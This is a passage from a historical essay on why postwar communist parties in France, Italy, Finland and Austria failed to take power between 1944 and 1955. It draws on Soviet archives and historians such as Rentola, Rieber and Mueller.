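| Share of the vote | 26 per cent in October 1945, 28 per cent in November 1946 | 19 per cent in June 1946, 31 per cent in April 1948 on a joint list with the Socialists |
| Time in government | 1944 to May 1947 | 1944 to May 1947 |
| Interior ministry, which ran the police | Never | Never |
| Trade unions | The leading force in the largest federation, the CGT | About two-thirds support in a movement of over 6 million |
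| Weapons | Resistance militias, later hidden depots | Partisan arms, many of them hidden in factories |

The French membership figure comes from *Jugoslav Communists Appeal to Moscow* (1948) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, which also counted nearly four million other supporters. The Italian membership and union figures come from Behan's *Going Further*, a study of the July 1948 unrest written from the revolutionary left. The Italian party alone won less than a quarter of the vote in 1946, but its Socialist allies won another 21 per cent.

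### Stalin's advice to Thorez in 1944

Maurice Thorez, the French party's general secretary, spent most of the war in Moscow. By November 1944, Charles de Gaulle's provisional government was running France and included two communist ministers. It had just ordered the patriotic militias, armed resistance groups with a strong communist presence, to disband, and the party was resisting the order.

Stalin received Thorez on 19 November, the evening before Thorez was due to fly home. According to the Soviet *Record of the Conversation of Comrade I.V. Stalin with the General Secretary* (1944), Thorez said the militias still had their weapons. Stalin thought the party could not justify this for long, because ordinary French people would ask why the communists needed their own forces now that France had a regular army and a government the Allies recognised. He told Thorez to turn the militias into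 a political organisation and hide the weapons.

Stalin also told Thorez to find allies, even weak ones, among socialists, radicals, trade unionists and peasants, so that anyone who attacked the communists would seem to be attacking the people. He said the party's youth movement should not call itself communist, because red flags frightened some voters, and the new alliance should avoid the word "front". He warned that the party was not strong enough "to club the government on its head", and that its enemies would strangle it if they provoked it into a fight. He said the alliance would serve for defence at first, and for attack if the situation changed.

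Thorez did as he was told. In January 1945 he announced that France should have one state, one army and one police force, and the party gave up the militias.

Stalin's argument was mostly about force. Thorez had told him that de Gaulle had five divisions with American weapons, while the guerrillas had only rifles. But Stalin also had a diplomatic reason for caution, because Germany was still fighting and an uprising behind the Allied front would have endangered an alliance he needed. De Gaulle was due in Moscow two weeks later to negotiate a treaty.

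### How the French communists lost office

The French party tried to gain more power by legal means. After the election of October 1945 it was the largest party in the assembly, and it asked for the ministry of foreign affairs, defence or the interior. De Gaulle refused all three. In December 1946 Thorez stood for prime minister and won 259 votes in the assembly, 51 fewer than he needed. The following month he became deputy prime minister in a new coalition. Another communist, François Billoux, became defence minister, but non-communists ran the army, navy and air force under him.

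In April 1947 workers at the Renault car factory went on strike over pay, and the French communist party decided to support them. On 4 May the communist ministers voted against their own government's wage policy, and the prime minister, Paul Ramadier, dismissed them. Their vote gave him reason enough to do so, though Washington welcomed the dismissals and France needed American loans. The party did not call a general strike, and its leaders seem to have expected to return to office soon. The events surprised Moscow, and in June Zhdanov wrote to Thorez to complain that nobody had told the Soviet party what was happening.

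At the Cominform's first meeting that September, the Soviet and Yugoslav delegates criticised the French and Italian parties for giving up their place in government so meekly. Both parties then turned to open opposition, above all to the Marshall Plan. In November a protest over tram fares in Marseille ended with a crowd storming the law courts and the town hall. Strikes spread to the mines, railways and factories, and at their height involved up to three million workers.

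The interior minister, Jules Moch, called up 80,000 reservists and sent troops and police to reopen the mines and stations. He also disbanded riot-police companies that he thought communists had infiltrated. On the night of 2 December saboteurs derailed an express train near Arras, killing at least 16 people. A week later the strike leaders sent the strikers back to work. Many non-communists then left the CGT and founded a rival federation, Force Ouvrière, with money from American unions.

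The strikes make more sense as a failed attempt to force a change of policy than as the insurrection some ministers believed they had defeated. The party never told its followers to overthrow the state, and Thorez was in Moscow while the strikes were spreading, which would be odd if he were about to seize power in Paris.

### What Stalin told Thorez in 1947

Thorez met Stalin again on 18 November 1947. According to the *Record of the Meeting of Comrade I.V. Stalin with the Secretary* (1947), Thorez complained that the Yugoslavs blamed his party for failing to take power when the Allies liberated France in August 1944. Stalin agreed with Thorez, saying that the French communists could not have seized power then, and that even if they had, they would have lost it because Anglo-American troops were in the country. He said the situation would have been completely different with the Red Army in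 France. Stalin added that Moscow had toyed with the idea of reaching Paris, and that the Red Army would have come if Churchill had opened the second front a year later. *Stalin's French strategy* (Dejevsky, 1996) reports a version of the minutes in which he also said that in that case "De Gaulle would have left."

Stalin had reason to be kind to Thorez, whom the Cominform had just humiliated, and his explanation also excused his own advice of 1944. The explanation is still plausible for that year, because about two million Allied soldiers had landed in France by the end of August. It works less well for 1947, when nearly all of those soldiers had left and French police and troops broke the strikes.

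Thorez also told Stalin that two senior comrades were organising former guerrillas and that the party had several hidden arms depots. Stalin approved and offered Soviet arms if needed, but he talked about self-defence and did not propose a rising. He mocked a French union leader who had declared a general strike that nobody joined. But he also disliked a speech in which Jacques Duclos, Thorez's deputy, had promised that the working class would not be provoked into insurrection. Stalin apparently wanted the French government to keep worrying about a rising, although he had no plans to order one.

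### Togliatti's coalition and the party's hidden weapons

Palmiro Togliatti, the Italian Communist leader, returned from Moscow in March 1944. The Allies held the south of Italy, where King Victor Emmanuel III still reigned and Marshal Pietro Badoglio, who had served Mussolini, was prime minister. The anti-fascist parties refused to join the government unless the king abdicated. Togliatti surprised them, and much of his own party, by offering to join at once and leave the question of the monarchy until after the war.

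Historians disagree about whether Togliatti or Stalin was behind the decision to cooperate. In Moscow, Togliatti drafted two opposite policies, dated 1 March 1944, one demanding abdication and the other accepting cooperation. Aldo Agosti, who published the document, concluded that Togliatti had worked hard to win Stalin over to cooperation. The Russian historian Mikhail Narinsky argued that Stalin imposed it when they met on the night of 3 March. The decision gave the party three years in government, while British and American forces controlled much of the country.

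The Italian party's compromises to stay in government tried its members' patience. As justice minister, Togliatti signed an amnesty in 1946 that freed many fascists. He also told the partisans to hand in their weapons, but thousands hid them instead. The party had grown too fast for its leaders to explain their strategy to everyone. Its Milan branch grew from 15,000 members in April 1945 to 110,000 in October, and Behan thinks that most industrial workers still associated communism with armed revolution, as in Russia in 1917. Many believed that the party's work in parliament was a ruse and that the order to rise up would come one day. The leaders let them think so, a habit that Italians called *doppiezza*, or duplicity.

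The party also kept a secret "reserve apparatus". Researchers have found no proof in the party's or the government's archives that this organisation was preparing to seize power, and its main purpose may have been to resist a right-wing coup.

In May 1947 the Christian Democrat prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, formed a government without the communists and Socialists. Togliatti again avoided a confrontation. In July he told his central committee that leaving office without calling for insurrection had raised the party's standing with the middle classes.

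### The Italian election of April 1948

Communists and Socialists fought the election together as the Popular Democratic Front. They told their supporters that they would win and printed victory posters. In late March Togliatti secretly asked the Soviet ambassador whether the party should prepare for an armed uprising. Molotov answered that the party could use weapons to defend itself if its opponents attacked, but should not try to take power by insurrection. Historians found his answer in the Soviet archives after 1991.

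The Front's opponents had powerful help.

- The CIA secretly gave money to the Christian Democrats and their allies. Estimates run from about 1 million dollars to 10 million.
- The American secretary of state, George Marshall, said that aid would stop if the communists won. Italian Americans wrote to their relatives with the same message.
- The United States, Britain and France proposed giving Trieste back to Italy. Moscow could hardly match this while Yugoslavia, still its ally, claimed the city.
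- Church organisations campaigned for the Christian Democrats. Pope Pius XII had said at Christmas that anyone who helped parties that denied God was "a deserter and traitor".

The Soviet Union was also paying the Italian communists, so both sides had foreign money. The communist takeover in Prague in February may have hurt the Front more than any of this, because it gave voters a recent example of what a communist-led coalition could become.

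The Christian Democrats won 48.5 per cent of the vote and 306 of the 574 seats. The Front won 31 per cent, and its two parties together received nearly a million fewer votes than in 1946. The Christian Democrats won by more than four million votes, so CIA money alone is unlikely to have decided the election. American food and fuel may have mattered more, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the Church's campaign or the coup in Prague.

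Behan offers another explanation, that the party's moderation had demoralised its own supporters. In a sample of 141 working-class areas in the north, the Front's loss was 14.9 per cent, against a national average of 8.8 per cent. That fits his argument, but Behan accepts that many of the missing votes went to a party formed by anti-communist Socialists in 1947. Workers who moved to that party are unlikely to have wanted a revolution.

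### The rising that stopped after three days

On 14 July 1948 Antonio Pallante, a right-wing student from Sicily, shot Togliatti three times outside parliament. Workers across Italy walked out as soon as they heard the news on the radio, without waiting for instructions.

In Genoa, 50,000 workers filled the city centre by early afternoon. The police sent out five armoured cars, and the crowd captured them. Former partisans set up roadblocks, disarmed soldiers and policemen, and took ten carabinieri prisoner. A communist union leader later recalled that the chief of police telephoned the partisans' association that evening to ask for men to guard his headquarters. In Milan, workers occupied the factories, and the local party secretary, Giuseppe Alberganti, told a huge crowd that this strike would not end like others.

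The national leaders now had to launch an insurrection or stop one. According to Togliatti's secretary, by late evening both men in charge, Pietro Secchia and Luigi Longo, opposed a rising. Secchia then sent his brother to the Soviet embassy, which answered that Moscow would not support any illegal action. The party sent experienced men to the main trouble spots. Longo advised one of them to let the movement grow if it was growing, and to "suffocate it completely" if it was fading.

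Genoa's communist leaders persuaded people to leave the roadblocks on the second day. In Milan the movement was still growing when the unions called off the strike on 16 July. Thousands of angry workers marched on the union building to ask why, and police had to protect Alberganti from them. According to official figures, 18 people were killed and 204 wounded over the three days. In 1948, particularly after July, the police seized 28 cannon, 995 machine guns, more than 27,000 rifles and muskets and 564 tons of explosives.

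Behan does not say whether a revolution could have succeeded, but he rejects the view that the party was too weak to try. He points out that the Bolsheviks had only about a quarter of the vote when they took power in 1917. He also thinks the Americans would have found it hard to intervene while dealing with the Greek civil war and the Berlin airlift. His comparison with 1917 leaves out the army. Russia's was falling apart when the Bolsheviks took power, while Italy's was not, although one Milan militant claimed decades later that some units had been ready to join the workers. The crowds in the industrial north also did not represent the whole country, which had just given the Christian Democrats a majority in parliament.

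### Stalin's comparison with Yugoslavia

In a letter of 4 May 1948, reprinted in Stalin's *Letters to the Central Committee of the Communist Party of Yugoslavia* (2022), the Soviet leaders told the Yugoslavs why the French and Italian parties had achieved less than Tito's. They denied that the Yugoslav party had any special qualities. The Red Army, they wrote, had come to its aid in a crisis and taken Belgrade, which created the conditions for the party to take power. Unfortunately, they added, that army "did not and could not render such assistance to the French and Italian CPs."

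The Soviet leaders wrote this to humble Tito, and they played down what his own partisans had done. But Stalin had said much the same to Thorez in private six months earlier, when he was trying to console him. Since he gave the same explanation to an ally and an opponent, he may well have believed it.

### Which bids tested the claim

Neither party took power, but a party that never tries cannot show whether trying would have worked.

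| Possible route to power | Did the party's leaders try it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| France, August 1944: seizing power at the liberation | No | De Gaulle took over |
| France, December 1946: Thorez as prime minister | Yes | He fell 51 votes short |
| France, November 1947: general insurrection | No, only mass strikes | Police and troops broke the strikes |
| Italy, April 1948: winning the election | Yes | The Front won 31 per cent |
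| Italy, July 1948: general insurrection | No, though local members began one | The leaders called it off |

The two legal bids for power are the direct tests of whether persuasion could replace force, and both failed. Huge memberships, a strong press and control of the biggest unions did not win the French communists a majority in the assembly or the Italian Front a majority at the polls. Both needed more supporters, since a majority would have put them in office without an army. Because neither won one, it is unknown whether they could then have kept control of the police and the army.

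The insurrections that the leaders did not attempt are weaker evidence, because their significance depends on why the leaders held back. If they expected to lose to stronger forces, force shaped the outcome even though nobody used it. Stalin's advice in 1944 fits this reading, since he warned that the party's enemies would strangle it. Foreign garrisons are a less straightforward explanation for Italy in 1948, because the last American troops, apart from a garrison at Trieste, had left in December 1947. But as they left, Truman announced that the United States would consider what to do if anyone threatened Italy's freedom. The Italian government also had its own army and police, and its interior minister, Mario Scelba, had been removing former partisans from the police.

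The leaders looked to Moscow for advice, but they did not need much restraining. If they had held back only because Moscow told them to, their inaction would be better evidence about Soviet diplomacy than about their chances of success. But Secchia and Longo had turned against a rising before they heard from the Soviet embassy in July 1948, and Togliatti had built his whole strategy on parliament and the middle classes. The two parties did not simply repeat Moscow's positions, either. According to the Yugoslav statement reproduced by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, they were the only Cominform members that had not sent Belgrade letters supporting the Soviet accusations that spring. Both did back the resolution against Tito in June.

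Genoa is the closest case to a test of force without Moscow's support. Armed workers controlled this major city for a day because the police were too weak to stop them. They gave it up when their party asked them to, before the army tried to retake it.

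## Finland under Soviet pressure, 1944–1948

After the war, Finland's communists had advantages that the French and Italian parties lacked. A Soviet-run commission supervised the government, and the Soviet navy had a base within an hour's drive of the capital. From 1945 a communist ran the interior ministry. But no Soviet army occupied the country, and by the end of 1948 the communists were out of office.

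### The armistice of 1944

Finland joined the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and sued for peace after a Soviet offensive broke through its lines in June 1944. Rieber found in the Moscow archives that the Soviet commission drafting the armistice terms wanted to occupy Helsinki and the other industrial centres. Marshal Shaposhnikov even wanted to declare the whole Finnish army prisoners of war. Stalin and Molotov dropped the idea of occupation. The archives contain no explanation, but Rieber thinks they saw no strategic need for it and expected the Finns to resist.

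The terms were still hard. Finland lost territory again, leased the Porkkala area to the Soviet navy and had to drive out the German troops in the north. It also had to legalise the Communist Party, put war criminals on trial and pay reparations of 300 million dollars in goods. Because the Soviets valued the goods at 1938 prices, the real cost was almost twice that. The Finns carried out these terms themselves, under an Allied Control Commission headed by Zhdanov. The United States had no seat on it, and the British representative nearly always followed the Soviet lead.

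In the March 1945 election, a communist-led alliance won 23.5 per cent of the vote and formed a coalition with the Social Democrats and the Agrarians. Yrjö Leino, a communist, became interior minister, and his party gained control of the State Police, the security service.

The communists never gained control of the army. Some of its officers had hidden weapons around the country in case the communists tried to seize power. When Leino found out, he arrested 564 people, including several generals. The Otago Daily Times reported in *Continuation of War* (1946) that he had accused staff officers of plotting to overthrow the government and resume the war with Russia, and had said that 4,131 people had been questioned. But the army kept its commanders. The hidden weapons suggest that a communist government would have faced armed resistance even if those commanders had accepted it.

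### Limited intervention

Rieber calls Soviet policy in Finland "limited intervention". Moscow pressed the government to carry out the armistice but expected the Finnish communists to take the initiative in domestic politics. Moscow would back them strongly only if their opponents obstructed the armistice. When some communists complained that Soviet tanks should have gone all the way to Helsinki, Zhdanov replied that each step by an independent communist movement was "worth more than hundreds of tanks".

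The trial of Finland's wartime leaders in 1945–1946 tested this policy. The Finns were slow to start it, and Zhdanov asked Stalin whether the commission should take over the proceedings. Stalin and Molotov told him to pressure the politicians and encourage demonstrations but leave the court alone, because interfering would make a bad impression on the public. The judges convicted the defendants, including former president Risto Ryti, by eight votes to seven. The sentences were short at first but became longer after Zhdanov complained.

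Juho Paasikivi, who had negotiated with Stalin in 1939, was now prime minister. He warned the right that blocking the trial would anger Moscow, and the left that he would resign if it asked for too much. Zhdanov considered him the main obstacle to a pro-Soviet Finland, but Stalin and Molotov thought he was the best protection against an anti-Soviet one.

Rieber treats Finland as an "experimental control" for the communist takeovers in Eastern Europe. Like Hungary and Romania, Finland had lost a war and had a Soviet-run commission, but the Soviet army did not occupy it and the communists did not take over. The comparison with Hungary supports the view that the Soviet army mattered more than the local communist party. Hungary's communists won only about 17 per cent of the vote in November 1945, less than Finland's had won that March, yet they ruled the country by 1948.

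But Finland is not a good control, because it differed in several respects. Its wartime leaders had made peace themselves, so the legal government stayed in place. It had a strong class of independent farmers and no oppressed minority for the communists to recruit. Rieber explains the outcome mainly by such conditions and by the timidity of the party's leaders. The lack of an occupation may also have weakened the party. Rieber points out that the Red Army had no opportunity to raise the standing of Finnish communists returning from exile, and about 300 of them came home almost unnoticed.

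### The treaty and the fallback plan

In the summer of 1947 the Soviet Union delayed ratifying the peace treaty until Finland had turned down Marshall aid. The commission then left Helsinki, and Stalin decided to bind Finland with a military treaty, as he was doing with Romania and Hungary.

Kimmo Rentola describes what followed in *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948*, on jkpaasikivi.fi (YYA is the Finnish abbreviation for the treaty). The Soviet ambassador had orders to get Paasikivi, now president, to Moscow without telling him the purpose was a military pact. Paasikivi refused to go.

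Moscow prepared another plan in case he could not be persuaded. Zhdanov and Georgi Malenkov told the Finnish party's leaders to win 101 of the 200 seats in parliament for forces under communist control. The leaders knew this was unrealistic and kept it from their members. "At this rate it will take a hundred years," said Hertta Kuusinen, one of the leaders and Otto Kuusinen's daughter.

A memorandum drafted with Soviet intelligence set out a quicker way to take power, based on events in Hungary. The State Police would arrest leading opponents, starting with the Social Democrats Unto Varjonen and Väinö Leskinen. The communists would then take over the cabinet from within and confirm their power in a rigged election.

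Stalin first tried a treaty, writing to Paasikivi on 22 February 1948, during the communist takeover in Prague, to propose a pact like the Soviet pacts with Hungary and Romania. After consulting parliament and his advisers for more than two weeks, Paasikivi agreed on 9 March to hold talks, on condition that parliament approve the result. He stayed in Helsinki, so the delegates in Moscow would have to refer every decision back to him.

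Also on 9 March, Leino hinted to the chief of defence, Aarne Sihvo, that secret operations might be under way. The State Police had given Leino forged evidence of a right-wing conspiracy that would have justified arrests. Sihvo took precautions, and so did the Social Democrats, who had their own network watching the communists. Later that month Hertta Kuusinen told a party meeting in Helsinki that Czechoslovakia's road was Finland's too. Newspapers reported her words prominently, and rumours of a coup spread.

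Leino was not a neutral witness, because Moscow had told the party in January to remove him as minister, which gave him a personal reason to turn against the party. According to Engelgard (2025), in *Finlandii zmagania o niepodległość w latach 1939−1950*, a review of Rentola's book on Finland and Stalin, he had also come to see the Soviet regime as a tyranny. Leino said that communism did not mean murdering people and sentencing them to death.

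The talks went better than the Finns could have expected. On 26 March Molotov told the Finnish prime minister, Mauno Pekkala, that the two sides could work from a Finnish draft if that would get the treaty through parliament. Under the treaty of 6 April, Finland promised to defend its own territory if Germany or an ally of Germany tried to attack the Soviet Union through Finland. Soviet troops could help only if both governments agreed. Unlike Hungary and Romania, Finland did not have to consult Moscow on its foreign policy, and the preamble recorded its wish to stay out of conflicts between the great powers.

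Finnish precautions peaked on the night before parliament debated the treaty on 27 April. No coup came. In May parliament passed a vote of no confidence in Leino because he had handed a group of prisoners to the Soviet authorities in 1945, and Paasikivi dismissed him. The communists called a wave of strikes but quickly accepted a compromise, on advice they took "with aching hearts", according to Hertta Kuusinen. Moscow cut the reparations to help them before the July election, but they and their allies lost 13 seats by Rentola's count and 11 by Rieber's. They left the government and stayed out for eighteen years.

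### Was there really a plan for a coup?

Historians disagree about how close Finland came to a coup. Rieber wrote in 1995 that there was no evidence of a communist conspiracy to seize power. The Finnish historian Osmo Jussila reached much the same conclusion in a 1990 book. According to Paavonen's review of that book, *Jussila torpederar kuppteorin* (1992), Jussila traced the reports of a coup one by one to rumours, people's expectations and boasting by ordinary party members. He thought the communists' campaigns that spring were meant to win the July election. Norman Naimark also found no evidence that the Soviets thought a coup in Finland would serve their interests, according to *A Continent Divided*, a review of his book in Inference.

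Rentola is the main historian on the other side. Una Bergmane, reviewing his book for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that he thinks Soviet-backed efforts to overthrow the government would very probably have gone ahead if Finland had refused the treaty.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a coup. Jussila was testing claims about an armed rising, and noted that the army had prepared for one like the 1924 attack in Tallinn, with armed gangs storming depots and garrisons. But he also thought the communists meant to use the State Police to eliminate their opponents, which is close to Rentola's account. Rieber, too, reports that the party's leaders discussed arresting the officers behind the arms caches, until Paasikivi put the security forces on alert. A wave of arrests followed by an election could have given the communists power without an attack on any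 barracks.

Rentola also saw more of the evidence than Rieber did. Much of the correspondence between Zhdanov and Stalin was in the Soviet presidential archive, which was closed when Rieber wrote. Engelgard notes that Rentola later got access to Stalin's papers there. Even so, a list of people to arrest doesn't show that Stalin ordered the arrests. A missing order proves little either way, because Stalin gave many of his instructions in person or by telephone, as Patryk Babiracki observes in a discussion of Naimark's book (Suny, Babiracki and colleagues, *Roundtable XXII-4*, 2020). The evidence supports a fallback plan that Stalin had not decided to use.

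### Why Stalin stopped

One reason was the difficulty of a takeover. Rentola thinks it would have required substantial military action, and Stalin knew from the Winter War how deadly that could be. More than 120,000 Soviet soldiers had died in that war, according to History Today's *‘How Finland Survived Stalin’ by Kimmo Rentola review*. In old age Molotov said it had been wise not to annex Finland, because its stubborn people would have been a wound that never healed. He had some reason to present a failure as good judgement. But Bergmane reports that by 1948 Stalin regretted not occupying Finland in 1944, so he seems to have thought he had missed his best chance.

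The Western reaction to Prague was another reason, and Rentola considers the worsening international situation decisive. On 17 March Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence pact. Stalin had to consider that harsh treatment of Finland might push Sweden towards the West, and he was also quarrelling with Tito and facing a crisis over Germany. Molotov's concession came nine days after the pact, which fits this explanation. But Pekkala had only just reached Moscow, so Molotov could hardly have made him the offer much earlier.

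Stalin could also get most of what he needed from a treaty. Soviet intelligence had learned that two senior Finnish generals, Erik Heinrichs and Oskar Enckell, believed Finland would have to side with the Soviet Union in a major war. Stalin trusted this information because the generals had not intended it to reach him.

Moscow kept up the pressure after the treaty was signed. Until mid-April, more than a week later, it sent stern instructions to the special groups that the Finnish party had set up for the fallback plan. Stalin may have wanted to keep the plan available until parliament approved the treaty.

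### What Soviet pressure achieved

| What Moscow wanted | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials of Finland's wartime leaders | Convictions, with longer sentences after Zhdanov complained |
| Refusal of Marshall aid | Finland refused it |
| A military treaty | Signed, but on Finnish terms |
| Land reform that would win over the peasants | The communists introduced a bill only in 1947, with the faults Soviet experts had told them to correct |
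| State ownership of big industry | The communists could not interest enough workers in it |
| Communists or political commissars in the army | The army stayed as it was |
| A parliamentary majority for the communists and their allies | They lost seats |

The Soviet Union, which could invade, made the first three demands to the Finnish government. For the others, it relied mainly on the Finnish communists to win support at home, and they failed. The comparison is imperfect because Stalin also cared more about Finland's foreign policy than about who owned its sawmills, and he never threatened war over land reform.

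The earlier illustration shows why a government might accept the treaty and still resist a takeover. The government in that example had an even chance of holding out and would keep only 40 of its 100 points if it yielded, so it gave in only if it put the chance of attack above about 0.86. If it can instead accept a treaty that leaves it with 85 points, the threshold falls to about 0.21. A president who thought an attack moderately likely could therefore sign the treaty and put his army on alert in the same month, as Paasikivi did.

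In Finland, too, coercive backing was not enough for a takeover. The Soviet Union had troops at its Porkkala base and a far larger army across the border, and the Finns made no preparations against intervention from the base. But these forces never moved against the government, so we cannot tell from this case what would have happened if they had.

Finland still made substantial concessions. Bergmane calls its changes in foreign policy an actual limitation of sovereignty, because the Finns had to adapt to what they thought Moscow wanted as well as to what it demanded.

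## Soviet-occupied Austria, 1945–1955

Soviet troops held Vienna and eastern Austria for ten years, but Austria did not become a communist state. Finland also avoided a communist takeover, but the Red Army never occupied it, so Austria is stronger evidence that occupation was not sufficient for a takeover. The Red Army captured Vienna, and Stalin approved a government there months before Western troops reached the city.

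From the summer of 1945, the Soviet zone covered Burgenland, Lower Austria and Upper Austria north of the Danube. Western armies held the rest of the country, with the Americans in Salzburg and Upper Austria south of the Danube, the British in Styria and Carinthia, and the French in Tyrol and Vorarlberg. The four powers also divided Vienna, which lay inside the Soviet zone, and shared control of its centre.

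| | Soviet troops | Western troops |
|---|---|---|
| April 1945 | About 700,000 | Not yet in Vienna |
| Winter of 1945–1946 | About 150,000 | About 110,000 |
| 1955 | 40,000 to 50,000 | About 20,000 |

The higher Soviet figure for 1955 comes from the National WWII Museum's *The Soviet Occupation of Austria*, and the lower one from the online encyclopaedia Austria-Forum. By either count, Soviet troops outnumbered Western ones until the occupation ended.

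### The Renner government

On 2 April 1945 Stalin telephoned Georgi Dimitrov, the former head of the Comintern, and told him to choose trustworthy Austrians to send home. *The USSR and the Fate of Austrian Communism 1944-1956*, by the historian Wolfgang Mueller (2017), uses Russian archives to trace what followed. The exiled communist leaders, Johann Koplenig and Ernst Fischer, drafted a programme for a bloc of parties in which communists would lead the police, "especially the political police". Dimitrov approved it, and the two men flew to Austria.

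The day after Stalin's call, Karl Renner, a retired Social Democratic chancellor, approached a Soviet officer and offered to help rebuild the country. Stalin told his commander to trust Renner. Renner formed a cabinet of three Social Democrats, three communists, four conservatives and two independents. He had at first refused to give the communists three posts, but a Soviet political officer seems to have changed his mind. Franz Honner, a communist, became interior minister, and Fischer education minister.

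Takeovers in much of Eastern Europe began this way, but as a precaution Renner had given every minister two deputies from the other parties and required the cabinet to decide unanimously. He claimed the right to decide himself when the cabinet could not agree, and used it to restore the pre-war constitution over the communists' protests. Honner filled the police with communists, but the Social Democrats and conservatives blocked most of his party's other plans.

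Soviet officers complained to Renner, who apologised and changed little. They could hardly press him further while they were trying to persuade the Western powers to recognise his government. The Western powers recognised it in October 1945, on condition that Austria hold elections, and its authority then extended to all four zones.

### The election of November 1945

The communists expected to do well. Mueller found estimates of 8 to 25 per cent of the vote, and Lewis (2000) writes in *Austria 1950* that the party had predicted 30 per cent. The party had grown from a handful of activists to more than 120,000 members in a few months, and the Soviets gave it trucks and paper for the campaign.

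On 25 November the Communist Party won 174,257 votes, or 5.42 per cent, and 4 of the 165 seats. The conservative People's Party won 85 and the Socialists, as the Social Democrats now called themselves, won 76. The law had excluded about 200,000 former Nazis from voting, so the communists could not blame them for the result.

The Red Army had brought the Communist Party into government, but it had also made it much harder for the party to persuade anyone. Koplenig and a colleague told Stalin that most Austrians had not fought against fascism or the war, and they mentioned "known incidents", meaning the crimes of Soviet soldiers. Red Army soldiers looted widely and, according to one estimate that the National WWII Museum cites, raped between 70,000 and 100,000 women in Vienna alone. Mueller writes that the communists' rivals needed only to tell voters that anyone who loved the Red Army should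 vote communist.

The communists lost the interior and education ministries and kept only a minister for electricity. A Socialist, Oskar Helmer, took over the interior ministry. The Soviets stopped courting the other parties, increased their help to the communists and ordered some defeated communist mayors and officials to stay in office. The Austrian result also led them to hurry the Social Democrats in their zone of Germany into a merger with the communists. A German communist leader's notes of a talk with a Soviet general that December contain the words "elections – danger – Austria".

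### The Control Agreement and the seized factories

Until 1946 the Allied Council of the four occupying powers had to approve Austrian laws, so the Soviet member could block any of them. Under the second Control Agreement, of 28 June 1946, the council could stop an ordinary law only if all four powers objected, so the elected government could pass most laws without Moscow's consent. The Soviets kept some influence over legislation. In January 1951, for example, they vetoed a law on the presidential election at the Austrian communists' request.

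Within days of signing, the Soviets took over the formerly German-owned property in their zone. Estimates range from about 280 firms to more than 450, with around 50,000 workers. The Soviets also controlled almost all of Austria's oilfields. Eurozine's *The Soviet occupation of Austria* interprets the signing and the takeover together as a shift from political to economic aims.

Factory managers also pressed workers to join the party under threat of losing their jobs. By 1954 about 28,000 of the 46,600 employees belonged to the party, its youth movement or an allied socialist group. British intelligence reported in 1948 that the Soviets had formed a force of several thousand well-armed guards from their base in the oilfields.

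Moscow approved at least 68.9 million schillings for the Austrian Communist Party and for "special operations" in Austria between 1946 and 1955, which Mueller equates to about 40 million euros today. In 1951 the party received 530,000 dollars, nearly as much as the far larger French party. The communists and their allies still won only 5.08 per cent of the vote in 1949 and 5.28 per cent in 1953. Ten years of subsidies, propaganda and jobs therefore left communist support about where it had started, although a party with a less hated sponsor might have gained more from them.

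### Arrests and the police

By 1955 the Soviets had arrested about 2,400 Austrians and executed some 150, according to the National WWII Museum. The charges included war crimes, spying and ordinary crime. In *De-nazification in Austria*, Stelzl-Marx writes that Soviet abductions of real and supposed war criminals seemed arbitrary.

Some of the victims were political opponents. The Soviets imprisoned the editor of the Socialist daily and several members of the Lower Austrian assembly, two of whom died in Soviet labour camps. They also sent Margarete Ottilinger, a senior official in the trade ministry, to Siberia. But they arrested no member of the government, and Mueller found no systematic attempt, like those in Eastern Europe, to drive the leaders of non-Communist parties into exile.

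The Soviets also protected communists in the police. When the government tried to transfer communist officers to the western zones, the Soviets forbade it or dismissed non-communist policemen in their own zone. This slowed Helmer down, but he still controlled most of the force.

### The partition plan

In 1947 the Austrian communists tried to regain power. On 5 May about 5,000 workers stormed the chancellor's office. A few weeks later Fischer secretly told the other parties that Stalin would never agree to a treaty ending the occupation unless the cabinet included more ministers Moscow trusted. This was a threat to keep Soviet troops in the country, and it failed as soon as it became public. The communists left the coalition in November, expecting Socialists to follow them, but none did.

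The Austrian Communists also worried that a treaty would take away their Soviet protectors, so they considered giving up the west of the country and keeping the east. In 1946 Koplenig had suggested that Moscow take over the whole economy of its zone and tie its trade to the Soviet Union. Moscow did not reply. In October 1947 Honner and the party's general secretary, Friedl Fürnberg, raised partition with a Soviet official in Budapest. They planned to ask Tito's advice as well, and he seems to have liked the idea.

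On 13 February 1948, in Moscow, Zhdanov told Koplenig and Fürnberg that partitioning Austria was unacceptable. Fürnberg answered that partition would be the best course if the occupation could not be ended, and that the Yugoslavs agreed. Zhdanov would not change his mind. He assured them that Austria would be in communist hands one day, but did not say how.

Mueller infers several reasons for the refusal, none of which Zhdanov gave the Austrians. The Soviet zone had about 1.5 million people and a weak economy, so it would have been a poor basis for a state. The Western powers would have kept the strategically more important part of the country, which might have joined West Germany. Stalin was also about to break with Tito. British intelligence reached a similar view that July without seeing any Soviet papers. In a report that Eurozine reprints, it said partition would probably help Moscow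 only if war seemed imminent.

### The strikes of 1950

In September 1950 the government secretly agreed with employers and unions to raise food prices sharply and wages by 10 per cent. A communist newspaper published the details. The first strikes began on 25 September in Linz, in the American zone, at a steelworks whose workers had voted for a right-wing party. The next day thousands marched on the chancellor's office in Vienna, and some fought the police. The communists then suspended the strike until they could hold a national meeting, which lost them several days.

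The second wave began on 4 October, after the government ignored the meeting's ultimatum. Strikers put up barricades in Vienna and filled tram rails with cement, but few workers joined them. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Communist Call for Strike in Austria Fails* (1950) reported that fewer than 5 per cent had stopped work. The government had announced that it would not pay strikers for lost time.

Soviet forces helped the strikers. On 26 September they refused to let the government move 1,000 policemen from the Soviet zone to the centre of Vienna. Strikers travelled in lorries from Soviet-run factories. At Wiener Neustadt, south of Vienna, police recaptured a post office from strikers, but the Soviet commandant ordered the police to give it back. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Clashes In Soviet Zone Of Vienna* (1950), Austrian police could not intervene in the Soviet sector of the city.

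But the Soviets did not send troops against the government or occupy its offices. Their factory managers objected to losing production, and many of their plants seem to have closed for only a day. Mueller cites a Politburo order forbidding the Austrian authorities to act against strikers, but it is dated 25 October, more than two weeks after the strike ended. That was too late to help the strike succeed, though the order could have protected strikers from punishment.

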